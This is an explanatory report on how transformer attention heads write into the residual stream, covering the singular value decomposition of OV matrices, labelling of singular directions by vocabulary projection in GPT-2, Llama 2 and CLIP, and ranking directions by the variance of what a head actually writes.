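# What attention heads write into the residual stream: singular directions, the logit lens and feature analysis

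## How an attention head adds information to a transformer's running state

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and computes, at every position, a score for each token that could come next. Its attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and its multilayer perceptrons (MLP layers) transform the information at each position separately. Both add vectors to a running sum called the residual stream. The vector that one head adds at one position is the head's write.

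Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour from its weights and internal values. For attention heads, much of this work involves understanding what they write into the residual stream. The usual framing comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), who rewrote the standard equations in an equivalent form that treats every head as a separate, additive unit. They worked mostly on toy models with one or two layers and no MLPs. They acknowledged that much of the mathematics had appeared in earlier papers, and their contribution was to use it to reverse-engineer models.

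### From token to prediction

GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the GPT-2 language models OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by present standards but is still often used to study individual heads. Suppose it receives the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The prompt has 14 tokens, and we are interested in what the model predicts will come after the last one, "to".

The model first looks up a learned vector for the token "to" and adds a second learned vector that stands for position 14. Both have 768 entries, and *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes their sum as the start of the residual stream at that position. Twelve layers follow. In each of them twelve attention heads and then one MLP compute vectors of 768 numbers and add them to the stream. After the last layer the stream at "to" is therefore

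x_final = x_0 + (144 head writes) + (12 MLP outputs).

Because the running state is a sum, a component can remove earlier information only by adding the negative of that information. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this.

Heads and MLPs read a normalised copy of the stream. Before each attention layer and each MLP, layer normalisation takes a copy of the vector, subtracts the mean of its 768 entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Elhage and colleagues point out that all of these operations except the division are fixed, so an analyst can merge them into the weights that come next. The division depends on the input, but it scales the whole vector at each position by a single number.

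After the last layer, the model normalises the stream a final time and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which turns its 768 numbers into one score, or logit, for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. GPT-2 reuses its embedding matrix for this step, as *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) notes. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. Because the final stream, x_final, is a sum and W_U is linear, we can calculate how much a particular write contributed to a logit if we hold the final normalisation fixed. We can also apply the final normalisation and W_U to an intermediate vector to see which tokens get the highest logits. This technique is called the logit lens.

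### Inside one head

Two of a head's four weight matrices, W_Q and W_K, determine how much it reads from each position. At the position of "to", the head multiplies the normalised vector by W_Q to get a query of 64 numbers. It also multiplies the normalised vector at each position up to and including "to" by W_K to get a key for that position. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by √64, gives a score for that key's position, and a softmax turns the 14 scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The weights for all pairs of positions make up the attention pattern. We write α_j for the weight on position j and n_j for the normalised vector there.

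The other two matrices settle what the head adds. W_V compresses each n_j into a value of 64 numbers; the head averages the values with the weights α_j; W_O expands the average back to 768 numbers:

y = (Σ_j α_j n_j W_V) W_O.

All of this is linear once the weights are known, so the averaging can just as well come first:

y = ν W_OV, with ν = Σ_j α_j n_j and W_OV = W_V W_O.

Here ν is the head's attention-weighted input and y is its write. The formulas below omit GPT-2's bias terms, which add the same constant vector to every write of a given head because the α_j sum to 1. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) derives the head's output in this form but keeps the biases by adding a row to the matrix.

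| Object | Shape in GPT-2 Small | Role |
|---|---|---|
| residual stream, one position | 1 × 768 | running sum of all writes |
| W_Q, W_K | 768 × 64 each | produce the attention pattern |
| W_V | 768 × 64 | compresses what the head reads |
| W_O | 64 × 768 | expands it into a write |
| W_OV | 768 × 768, rank at most 64 | maps ν to the write y |
| W_U | 768 × about 50,000 | maps the final stream to logits |

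Standard descriptions of attention instead join the averaged values of all twelve heads into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that the two descriptions are equivalent, because if the large matrix is split into twelve blocks, one per head, the product equals the sum of twelve separate writes.

In this formula, the attention pattern determines which positions contribute, and W_OV determines what a given contribution does to the stream. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a model is run once to record every attention pattern, then run again with the patterns frozen at their recorded values. If the model has no MLPs and normalisation is set aside, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. The write still depends on the pattern through ν, so the same W_OV will produce quite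 different writes on two prompts where the head attends to different words.

W_OV has 589,824 entries, but its rank cannot exceed 64 because everything the head moves must pass through the 64 numbers between W_V and W_O. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) concludes that a head reads from and writes to only a small subspace of the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, that subspace has at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions. Two heads could use subspaces that do not overlap, but the model's 144 heads could not all do so, since at 64 dimensions each they would need 9,216 dimensions.

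This report treats vectors as rows, so the product is W_V W_O. Elhage and colleagues use columns and write W_O W_V, which is the transpose of the same map. A reader who decomposes one version while following a text that uses the other will mistake the directions a head reads for those it writes.

### The singular value decomposition

The individual entries of a residual-stream vector have no obvious meaning. Ignoring normalisation, we could rotate the whole 768-dimensional space, and every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. We should therefore describe W_OV in terms of directions, and its singular value decomposition gives a set of directions that depends only on the matrix.

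For example, the 2-by-2 matrix M with rows (4, 6) and (−3, 8) maps an input row vector u to the output uM. Among inputs of length 1, u_0 = (0.6, 0.8) gives the longest output, (0, 10), which has length σ_0 = 10 and direction v_0 = (0, 1). The next input, u_1, gives the longest output among inputs of length 1 at right angles to u_0. Apart from its sign, the only candidate is u_1 = (0.8, −0.6), whose output is (5, 0), so σ_1 = 5 and v_1 = (1, 0).

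The two outputs are always perpendicular as well. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* gives a geometric reason. If the outputs were not perpendicular, rotating u_0 slightly towards or away from u_1 would produce an output longer than σ_0, but u_0 was chosen to produce the longest output.

Every real matrix has a decomposition of this kind. Writing u_kᵀ v_k for the matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th entry of u_k times the b-th entry of v_k,

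M = Σ_k σ_k u_kᵀ v_k.

The σ_k are the singular values, positive and in decreasing order. The u_k are unit vectors perpendicular to one another, and so are the v_k. In the example, the first term has rows (0, 6) and (0, 8), the second has rows (4, 0) and (−3, 0), and they add up to M.

For a head, put W_OV in place of M and multiply from the left by the input ν. In each term ν meets u_k first, and the product of the two is a single number, ν · u_k. This gives the formula on which everything later depends:

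y = Σ_k σ_k (ν · u_k) v_k.

The head measures how much of its input lies along the read direction u_k, multiplies that amount by the gain σ_k, and adds the result to the stream along the write direction v_k. It does this for up to 64 directions at once, usually labelled from SV0, which has the largest singular value, to SV63. The coefficient of direction k is ν · u_k. Since ν is a weighted sum over positions, the coefficient equals Σ_j α_j (n_j · u_k), so one can trace it back to the words that contributed to it.

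The weights determine σ_k and the two directions, but the coefficient depends on the text and can reverse the order of importance. For the example matrix, the input ν = (3, −2) gives coefficients of 0.2 for SV0 and 3.6 for SV1, so the write is 10 × 0.2 × (0, 1) + 5 × 3.6 × (1, 0) = (18, 2). SV1 contributes nine times as much as SV0 despite having half the gain. With ν = (1, 2), the coefficients are 2.2 and −0.4, the write is (−2, 22), and SV0 contributes more.

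### Circuits and the indirect-object task

To tell whether any of this affects a prediction, we need a task for which researchers already know roughly what the heads do. The prompt about Mary and John comes from the best-studied task of this kind. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, built prompts from 15 templates in which the first clause introduces two people and the second repeats one of them. The repeated name is the subject (John), the other is the indirect object (Mary), and the model should predict the indirect object. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 Small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time. The indirect object's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in its favor.

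Researchers still use the task, but not all of them report accuracy near 99%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% for GPT-2 Small, presumably because it requires the correct name to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, not just one alternative.

Wang and colleagues looked for the circuit that produces this behaviour. They treated the model as a graph, with heads and MLP layers as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A circuit is a part of that graph that produces a given behaviour. To test their proposed circuit of 26 heads, they replaced the output of every other head with its average over prompts that contain three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar of the sentence but removes the information about who should receive the drink. The circuit retained 87% of the original logit difference. It is probably incomplete, because deleting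 certain groups of heads from both the circuit and the full model left their logit differences as much as 3.09 apart. Wang and colleagues also did not analyse the MLPs in any detail.

Two types of head from this circuit matter most for what follows. At the final position, name-mover heads (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, where L9H6 means layer 9, head 6, both counted from 0) read from earlier names and write a vector that raises the logit of the name they attend to. S-inhibition heads (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10) read from the second "John" and write a signal that changes the name movers' queries so that they attend less to John and more to Mary. On average, the name movers put a weight of 0.59 on the indirect object, Mary, so over half of their ν is the normalised vector from her position.

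The remaining types play supporting parts:

- Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on that the name has occurred before.
- Induction heads supply similar information by a longer route, with the help of previous-token heads, which copy information about each token to the position after it.
- Negative name movers write against the name they attend to and so reduce the model's confidence.
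- Backup name movers contribute little until someone disables the regular ones, and then largely make up for the loss.

Indirect object identification can also be solved more simply. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained very small models from scratch on a symbolic version with six names. With one layer and one head, the model split its probability about evenly between the two names in the prompt, but with two heads it reached perfect accuracy. The first head wrote roughly the sum of the directions for the right and wrong names, and the second wrote roughly their difference, so the wrong name mostly cancelled out in the residual stream. Neither write cleanly isolates the answer on its own. This toy setting, with only 60 possible sequences, is weak evidence about GPT-2, but it shows that a head's write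 can be misleading when judged apart from what else the model adds to it.

### Which directions matter?

The singular value decomposition of a name mover's W_OV gives up to 64 pairs of read and write directions, sorted by gain. The directions with the highest gain may not be the best ones to examine first. Ahmad and colleagues searched GPT-2 Small for small sets of singular directions that preserve the model's predictions on the indirect-object task and two others, and the sets they found did much better than sets with the largest singular values. They also acknowledge that a singular direction need not correspond to one meaningful operation. Other methods, such as sparse autoencoders (networks that learn to rebuild a vector from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions), may split the same write into different directions.

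A direction is task-relevant if its coefficient differs between inputs that need different answers and if changing the coefficient changes the answer. For the prompt above, the coefficient of a task-relevant direction would depend on whether Mary or John should get the drink, and changing the coefficient would make the model name the wrong person. Which of its 64 directions does a head use on real text, and are those directions task-relevant?

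## Decomposing the weights and labelling each direction with tokens

A head's write directions lie in the residual stream, so multiplying one of them by the unembedding gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores often share a theme. An analyst can therefore label all 64 directions of a head before running the model on any text, and use the labels to choose which directions to measure first. The labels don't show which directions the head uses, because they don't include the coefficients.

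Millidge and Black (2022) introduced this method in *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices Are Highly Interpretable*. Other researchers had already projected the weights of single MLP neurons onto the vocabulary, but Millidge and Black thought the best-known examples were cherry-picked and that most neurons mixed several themes. They got much clearer token lists from singular vectors.

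### From weights to token lists

For one head of GPT-2 Small, the procedure is as follows:

1. Fold in the normalisation gain: multiply each row of W_V by the learned scale that layer normalisation applies to the matching entry of its input.
2. Centre the weights: subtract from each column of W_V its mean, and from each row of W_O its mean.
3. Form W_OV = W_V W_O and decompose it. Software will return 768 singular values, but all after the first 64 are zero apart from rounding error.
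4. Multiply each v_k by W_U to get about 50,000 token scores.
5. Sort the scores and list the top ten or twenty tokens at both ends, next to k and σ_k.

Millidge and Black describe only the last three steps. The first two come from later work such as *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026), which applies a similar procedure to the image model CLIP. Both steps can change the singular directions, and therefore the labels, without changing what GPT-2 computes.

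The head reads n_j = z_j diag(γ) + β, where z_j is the centred and rescaled vector at position j, γ holds the learned gains and β the learned shifts. Folding moves diag(γ) into the matrix, which can change the write directions even though the gains act on the input side. The example matrix M with rows (4, 6) and (−3, 8) has singular values 10 and 5, and its first write direction is (0, 1). If the second input entry has a gain of 0.1, the folded matrix has rows (4, 6) and (−0.3, 0.8). Its singular values are about 7.2 and 0.7, and its first write direction is about (0.55, 0.84). In a real head, the 64 write directions still span the same subspace after folding (unless some gain is zero), but each direction may change within that subspace.

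Folding also changes the input from the n_j to the z_j, so the coefficient of a folded direction is the inner product of u_k with the weighted sum of the z_j. The shift β adds a constant to every write, as the biases do.

Centring removes the part of a write that is the same in all 768 entries. This part has no effect on later components, because layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries before they read the residual stream. The supplement to *From Weights to Concepts* justifies centring by noting that in CLIP a layer normalisation precedes every block and the final projection. The same is true of GPT-2. Llama 2's normalisation divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, so centring its write weights would change the model.

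Ahmad and colleagues add an extra row for the biases, which requires an extra input entry fixed at 1. The decomposition then covers the constant part of the head's output as well as the part that depends on the text. A head with large biases may have a leading direction that it writes at nearly the same strength on every prompt. Including the biases helps account for the whole output, but a reader would learn little from that direction's label about how the head responds to different inputs.

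It is easy to label the read directions instead of the write directions. With inputs as rows, the write directions are the right singular vectors of W_OV. PyTorch's `torch.linalg.svd` returns them as the rows of Vh, while the older `torch.svd` returns them as the columns of V. Because W_OV is square, taking a row where a column belongs produces a vector of the right length and no error message. Taking the read directions by mistake is even harder to notice, since they often produce readable lists too. In one CLIP head, Gentile and colleagues found pairs that read orange and write purple, or read yellow and write blue. Someone who labelled the read directions would correctly conclude that the head deals with colours, but would get every individual colour wrong.

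The sign of each pair is arbitrary. Replacing u_k and v_k by −u_k and −v_k leaves the product u_kᵀ v_k unchanged, so software may return either version. The coefficient changes sign along with v_k, so the write stays the same. This is why step 5 lists both ends. If v_k favours "fire" at one end and "ice" at the other, the head raises "fire" relative to "ice" when the coefficient is positive and does the opposite when it is negative. Calling v_k "the fire direction" therefore describes only half of what the head can do with it, and another run of the same code may put "ice" at the top of the list. When Millidge and Black removed a direction from a matrix and decomposed the result again, some of the remaining lists had swapped ends.

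### The clusters in GPT-2 Medium

Most of Millidge and Black's examples come from GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads and OV matrices that also have rank 64. In L22H10, the directions after the first concern written and recorded culture: SV1 corresponds to words for writing, SV2 and SV3 to recordings, SV4 and SV5 to journals, newspapers and reading, and SV6 to social media, especially Twitter. Millidge and Black often found that a head had a broad subject and each of its directions a narrower one. L19H5, for instance, covers law, with separate directions for subjects such as lawsuits, prisons, insurance and marriage.

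Other heads are less consistent. Millidge and Black could find no common subject for L22H3, although many of its directions are clear individually: frost and cold, rain and water, dogs and other animals, killing and the undead. One of its directions has fire at one end and ice at the other. L22H8's directions are mostly about places, but one is about computer operating systems. In L22H2, some directions match punctuation patterns and others make no sense.

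The direction with the largest singular value, SV0, is usually the least informative. Millidge and Black report that it almost always has the most frequent tokens in the vocabulary at one end and the least frequent at the other, so an analyst who labels only SV0 will tend to learn only about token frequency.

The lists were most readable in roughly layers 15 to 22 and became steadily less so towards the input. By about layer 5, Millidge and Black could not name a theme for most directions. Early heads may still do something intelligible, since they may well write information for other heads that cannot be expressed simply in output tokens.

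As a control, Millidge and Black applied the same steps to random Gaussian matrices and got no meaningful lists, so the unembedding does not turn every direction into a readable list. But this does not show that the singular directions are special within a head, since a trained head may write into a subspace where most directions look meaningful. One could test this by drawing random directions from the head's own 64-dimensional write space and asking labellers to compare them with the singular directions without knowing which are which.

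Millidge and Black also deleted individual directions by subtracting σ_k u_kᵀ v_k from W_OV, which leaves the other terms unchanged. On a prompt that strongly called for "fire", deleting the fire direction of L22H3 lowered the log-probability of "fire" much more than deleting other directions did, and deleting a direction they had labelled "ice" raised it. So these labels predicted something about the output. However, a single deletion rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, which they attribute to similar processing in many other layers.

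### How many directions are readable?

Millidge and Black estimate that about 70–80% of the top 50 singular vectors in the later blocks are highly interpretable. Their systematic counts are all for MLP weights, so this estimate is not a measurement of attention heads. They report that a head's directions often start to degrade at around the thirtieth, while MLP directions stay meaningful for longer. If only the first 30 or so of a head's directions were interpretable, the share of its top 50 could not be much above 60%.

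Millidge and Black labelled by hand the first 40 singular directions of the MLP input matrix in each of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers, which took about six hours for 960 directions. They counted a direction as interpretable if about 70–80% of its listed tokens fitted one theme, and rejected directions that clearly mixed several. Directions in later layers were more interpretable. Within a layer, the first direction was uninterpretable, the middle ones were the most interpretable, and later ones were less so. They did not label the attention heads by hand, because labelling 50 directions in each of the model's 384 heads would have meant reading 19,200 token lists, or about 100 hours of work.

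To label a larger sample, Millidge and Black used GPT-3. They prompted it first to identify what the words in a list had in common, then to judge whether the proposed answer was right, and counted a direction as interpretable if it passed both steps. They ran this on the first 30 directions of the MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large. The share of interpretable directions again rose with depth, often from 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in late ones. Across ranks, however, it stayed at around 70–80%, with no dip at the first direction and no decline afterwards. Millidge and Black call this a major inconsistency with their hand labels.

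One cause may be the prompt, whose worked examples include a list of very common words such as "the", "and", "of" and "for", with the model answer that most of them are prepositions. Millidge and Black treated lists of frequent words as uninterpretable when they labelled by hand, so this example contradicted their own rule for the kind of list that SV0 tends to produce. They also found that GPT-3 reported themes that were not there when the prompt contained too many positive examples, and rejected every list when it contained too many negative ones. The counts support the claim that many MLP directions have readable lists and that later layers have more of them. They are too sensitive to the labelling method to show how readability depends on rank, and they do not cover heads.

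### When singular directions mix

Two singular values that are equal, or nearly so, cause a problem for labelling. Suppose that σ_0 = σ_1 = σ. The first two terms of the decomposition add up to σ(u_0ᵀ v_0 + u_1ᵀ v_1). Now rotate both pairs by the same angle θ:

u_0′ = cos θ u_0 + sin θ u_1 and u_1′ = −sin θ u_0 + cos θ u_1,

with v_0′ and v_1′ defined in the same way. When we expand u_0′ᵀ v_0′ + u_1′ᵀ v_1′, the mixed terms cancel, and since cos² θ + sin² θ = 1 the sum is the same as before. Every angle gives a valid decomposition of the same matrix. The matrix determines the plane that the two write directions span, but no particular pair of directions within it.

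Near-equality is almost as bad. Compare these two blocks:

| Rows of the block | Singular values | Write directions |
|---|---|---|
| (5.01, 0) and (0, 4.99) | 5.01, 4.99 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| (5, 0.01) and (0.01, 5) | 5.01, 4.99 | (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) |

The two blocks differ by at most 0.01 in any entry, but their singular directions differ by 45 degrees. If (1, 0) favours city names and (0, 1) favours colours, the first block gives one list of cities and one of colours. The second gives one list that mixes cities with colours and another that has cities at one end and colours at the other.

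Millidge and Black heard this objection soon after they published. Their first plot of the singular values ran past rank 64, and the sudden drop to zero hid the spacing of the first 64 values, which made the objection look serious. They replied that these 64 values decline roughly exponentially to about 0.6 and that none is close enough to its neighbour to make instability likely.

That answer is fair for rounding error but less reassuring about the choices in steps 1 and 2. If the largest singular value is around 10, an even decline to 0.6 puts neighbouring values less than 5% apart, and folding in the gains can easily change a matrix by more than that. Two analysts working correctly can therefore get different token lists for SV20 of the same head.

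The *SVDInterpreter* module in TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying language models, returns the singular vectors of a chosen head or MLP matrix. The developers use L22H10 of GPT-2 Medium as their example. They warn in the documentation that numerical instability makes the results inconsistent across devices, and that the library's default settings do not replicate Millidge and Black's results very well. The inconsistency is unsurprising, as PyTorch offers several SVD algorithms that trade accuracy against speed, and even an exact algorithm may return either sign. The poor replication is probably because the library folds in the LayerNorm gains and centres the weights by default. A simple check is to run the decomposition with and without these steps and compare the write directions by cosine similarity, ignoring sign. Where two neighbouring directions have mixed, it is safer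 to label the plane they span than either direction alone.

The decomposition also forces its directions to be perpendicular, but the features a head writes need not be. Suppose a head reads two perpendicular inputs with equal gain, writing f_1 = (1, 0) for the first and f_2 = (0.6, 0.8) for the second. Its singular write directions point along f_1 + f_2 and f_1 − f_2, with singular values of about 1.26 and 0.63. SV0 mixes the two features and SV1 places them at opposite ends, even though the head has no separate mechanism for contrasting them.

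Millidge and Black suspected that pairs such as fire and ice, which share a direction in L22H3, reflect how the model stores opposites in the residual stream, but they had not tested this. A head that writes two overlapping features, one for fire and one for ice, could produce the same token lists.

A head's decomposition may also have too few directions to give each feature its own. Many researchers think that language models represent far more features than the residual stream has dimensions, by giving them directions that are only approximately perpendicular. If so, a head could write hundreds of slightly overlapping features, but its decomposition has at most 64 terms. Millidge and Black accept that their method cannot recover such a set of features, but suggest that if a model places related features close together, a singular direction may still be a useful average of them.

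A list of top tokens describes only part of a direction, even one that is stable and has a clear theme. The top twenty tokens are a tiny part of a ranking of 50,000, and people are good at finding themes after the fact. Millidge and Black tried to search the weights by topic by turning a set of query words into a vector and looking for singular vectors with high cosine similarity to it. When they used a singular vector's own top tokens as the query, the similarity was only about 0.5, which corresponds to a quarter of the vector's squared length. They did not know why, and some of the loss may come from converting tokens back into vectors. Still, a direction whose top tokens are all about fire may do more than promote words about fire.

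Readable themes can arise simply because words occur in similar contexts, so they also don't show that a head performs some operation on meanings. Latent semantic analysis, an older technique for searching documents, yields readable themes by applying the same decomposition to a table of how often each word occurs in each document.

### Labels for code and language heads in Llama 2

Evidence about when a head matters can strengthen the labels on its directions. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) first scored how much each head in Llama 2-7B contributes to the residual stream, judging a vector's importance by how close it is to the sum it helps form. They averaged the scores over 1,000 sentences from each of several domains and found heads that were unimportant on general web text but important on code, arithmetic or languages other than English. They then decomposed W_OV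 for some of these heads and projected the write directions onto the vocabulary.

| Head | More important on | Direction | Some of its top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| L19H17 | code | 4 | return, returns, returning, returned |
| L17H25 | code | 1 | userId, filename, className |
| L17H25 | code | 2 | iOS, Xcode, Apple, iPhone |
| L17H25 | code | 3 | java, JVM, Servlet, scala |
| L23H6 | non-English text | 2 | immagini, tout, pour, rappres |
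| L13H17 | non-English text | 3 | Queensland, Sydney, Australian, bush |

For the code heads, the importance scores and the token lists fit together well. They are largely independent evidence, since the scores come from running the model on text and the lists come from the weights. The two are harder to reconcile for L13H17. From its token list alone, most people would label direction 3 "Australia", which gives no reason to expect the head to matter for Russian, Italian or Spanish. Ferrando and Voita note that this head's directions promote places and currencies. That is a plausible explanation for its importance on multilingual text, but it came after the result.

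They show ten directions from four heads and claim only that some heads write interpretable concepts, so their results don't establish how common such heads are. They also did not measure which of a head's directions made up its output on the code or the foreign-language sentences, so L17H25's importance on code may come from the directions in the table or from others.

### Sparse sums of concepts in CLIP

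Gentile and colleagues addressed the weakness of short lists more directly, using CLIP. CLIP consists of an image network and a text network trained to map matching pictures and captions to nearby vectors in a shared space. A write direction in the image network can therefore be projected into that space and compared with the vector of any phrase. They analyzed all 4,096 singular directions in the last four layers of a version with 16 heads per layer and rank 64 per head, and took their phrases from ConceptNet, a database of over 1.3 million concepts.

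Listing the nearest phrases can mislead when no single phrase fits. If a direction stands for a red apple and the database contains only "red" and "apple", the nearest phrase gives half the meaning. Gentile and colleagues approximate each direction by a weighted sum of a few concepts, with no negative weights. Their algorithm picks one concept at a time. It scores each candidate by its inner product with the part of the direction not yet captured by the sum, plus a bonus for similarity to the concepts already chosen. It then refits all the weights, recomputes the remaining part and repeats until it has K concepts. Without the bonus, this is a standard method that reconstructs directions relatively well but tends to choose unrelated concepts. A larger bonus gives more coherent sets but less accurate reconstructions.

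With K = 5, SV0 of L23H8 was decomposed into phrases about red ("pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds"), and SV0 of L22H7 represented winter. SV0 of L20H4 combined "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which have little in common except the number two, and this would be hard to express with a list of output tokens. SV0 has a clear meaning in all three heads, unlike in GPT-2. This may be because CLIP's image network does not predict tokens, so its leading directions do not reflect token frequency.

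Gentile and colleagues measure fidelity as the cosine similarity between a direction and its reconstruction. Averaged over the four layers, it stays below 0.7 in their plots even with 50 concepts, so the reconstructions account for less than half of the squared length of a typical direction. Fidelity is lower in the earlier layers, and in the last layer it is slightly lower for read directions than for write directions. But replacing the last layer's write directions with their reconstructions hardly reduced accuracy on several image-classification benchmarks. They suspect that much of the unexplained part is noise or has no name in human language. The unexplained part could also matter for abilities that those benchmarks do not test.

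Because the weights cannot be negative, a sum of this kind describes only one end of a direction. The sign of v_k is arbitrary, so which end it describes depends on the sign the software returns. The algorithm would choose other concepts for −v_k.

The labels were still good enough to guide an edit. The Waterbirds dataset has pictures of birds against backgrounds that do not match their habitat, and a classifier that relies on the background misclassifies them. Gentile and colleagues had a language model rate how strongly each direction's concepts related to backgrounds or locations, then set σ_k to zero for directions that scored 3 or more out of 5.

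| Edit | Overall accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Same number of random directions | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Whole heads, chosen by an earlier method | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Directions labelled as background | 82.7 | 70.6 |

The comparison with random directions shows that the labels carried information about what the directions do. However, removing whole heads already gave most of the improvement, and the finer labels added 0.9 points overall and 2.6 on the worst group. Other edits achieved less. Rescaling directions by their relevance to a classification task raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 points on three datasets, and suppressing directions with unsafe concepts barely changed how often the model retrieved safe images for unsafe text (from 29.3% to 29.5%).

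Gentile and colleagues call their method data-free, which is nearly right. It finds the directions without images, but uses an average over a large image collection to align images with text. They acknowledge in a footnote that the contribution of a write direction also depends on the input and the attention scores, so measuring how strongly a head uses a labelled direction requires running the model.

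## Why a large singular value does not show what a head writes

A head can have a large singular value for a direction that its inputs hardly contain, or that they always contain in the same amount. Gentile and colleagues carefully describe the singular vectors as identifying the most significant features that a head is *capable* of extracting and writing.

The weights do limit how much a head can write along each direction. With the normalisation gains folded into the weights, every vector that a head reads in GPT-2 Small has 768 entries with mean 0 and variance 1, so its length is √768, or about 27.7. The attention-weighted input ν is an average of such vectors and cannot be longer. The coefficient of any direction therefore lies between −27.7 and 27.7, and the head can write at most 27.7σ_k along v_k. One pronoun direction in GPT-2 Small has a gain of 22.07, but this shows little about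 what the head writes unless we also know the coefficients it multiplies. In a head whose singular values fall from 10 to 0.6, the highest limit is about 17 times the lowest, and coefficients can easily differ by a larger factor.

The same issue arises for the matrix W_Q W_Kᵀ, which determines where a head attends. *SVD-Attention* (2026) begins with the question of whether real inputs use all the directions that the rank of this matrix allows.

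### From gain to variance

Suppose we run the model on many prompts and record ν at the same position in each. Let C be the covariance matrix of these inputs, so that its entry in row a and column b is the covariance between the a-th and b-th entries of ν. The write directions are perpendicular unit vectors, so the amount the head writes along v_k is y · v_k = σ_k (ν · u_k). Across the prompts, the coefficient ν · u_k has variance u_k C u_kᵀ, which gives

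variance written along v_k = σ_k² u_k C u_kᵀ.

The variance of the write along v_k is σ_k² u_k C u_kᵀ (σ_k² u_kᵀ C u_k in texts that treat vectors as columns). The factor σ_k² comes from the weights and the rest comes from the data. A direction with a gain of 10 and a coefficient with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a variance of 1, while a direction with a gain of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 has a variance of 4. Since the v_k are perpendicular, these variances add up to the total variance of the write, so we can calculate each direction's share.

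This ranks the singular directions, but the writes may vary most along some other direction, between two of the v_k. To find it we need the covariance matrix of the whole write, W_OVᵀ C W_OV. Its eigenvectors are the principal axes of the writes: the first is the direction along which they vary most, the next is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to that, and so on. Substituting the decomposition of W_OV gives

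W_OVᵀ C W_OV = Σ_j Σ_k σ_j σ_k (u_j C u_kᵀ) v_jᵀ v_k.

u_j C u_kᵀ is the covariance between the coefficients of directions j and k. If it is zero for every pair of different directions, only the terms with j = k remain, and the singular write directions are the principal axes. This happens, for example, when every u_k is an eigenvector of C. Ordering the directions by variance can still give a different result from ordering them by singular value, because a direction with a small gain may have a coefficient that varies a lot. The two orders match only if σ_k² u_k C u_kᵀ decreases with k, which is guaranteed if the inputs vary equally in all directions, so that C is a multiple of the identity matrix.

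We have no reason to expect the coefficients to be uncorrelated on real text. For example, if one direction responds to names and another to capital letters, their coefficients will rise and fall together on almost any English text.

Correlation between coefficients can move the direction of greatest variance away from the singular directions. Take the matrix M from earlier, with singular values 10 and 5, and suppose that the coefficients of SV0 and SV1 have variances 1 and 4 and a covariance of 1. The head then writes a variance of 10² × 1 = 100 along v_0 and 5² × 4 = 100 along v_1, with a covariance of 10 × 5 × 1 = 50 between them. The principal axes of the writes are v_0 + v_1, with a variance of 150, and v_0 − v_1, with a variance of 50. An analyst could not tell from the weights alone that the direction of greatest variance combines v_0 and v_1 equally, because the weights give v_0 twice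 the gain of v_1.

We can also use the data to scale W_OV before decomposing it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* does this to compare heads, because comparing the raw matrices may mislead. The method finds the principal axes of a set of activations and scales the input side of W_OV by how much the data vary along each, which gives C^(1/2) W_OV in our notation. The right singular vectors of this matrix are the principal axes of the writes, and its squared singular values are proportional to the variances along them. We can then restrict the dataset to cases where a particular interaction between queries and keys affects the output, to see what a head moves in those cases.

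The formula describes the head's actual writes only if C is the covariance of ν. The covariance of the residual stream at single positions is easier to obtain, but it ignores where the head attends. If a name mover attends almost entirely to names, the variation in its ν comes mostly from differences between names, even if most positions in the text contain other words.

### A toy head with two answers

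Consider a head with only two singular directions, and prompts that call for either answer A or answer B, in equal numbers.

| | SV0 | SV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Singular value | 10 | 2 |
| Coefficient when the answer is A | 0.50 | +1 |
| Coefficient when the answer is B | 0.52 | −1 |
| Amount written for A | 5.0 | +2 |
| Amount written for B | 5.2 | −2 |
| Difference between A and B | 0.2 | 4 |
| Mean write | 5.1 | 0 |
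| Variance of the write | 0.01 | 4 |

SV0 has five times the singular value of SV1, and the head writes more along SV0 on every prompt, but the amount is nearly the same whichever answer is right. The amount written along SV1 differs by 4 units between the answers, compared with 0.2 along SV0, and its variance is 400 times as large. SV0 is therefore the dominant direction by singular value and mean write, but SV1 is dominant by variance.

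This head behaves almost like a bias along v_0. Heads may also write a similar amount on most prompts along the token-frequency directions that Millidge and Black found at SV0. If so, the token lists for those directions would be correct but would not show how a head helps the model choose between two names.

A direction with high variance may also be irrelevant to the task. Suppose the toy head has a third direction with a singular value of 1.5, whose coefficient is +4 in formal text and −4 in casual text, regardless of the answer. The head then writes +6 or −6 along it, with a variance of 36, nine times that of SV1. This direction ranks first by variance but does not separate A from B. To find directions that may matter for the task, we should compare the head's average write along each direction when the answer is A with its average when the answer is B.

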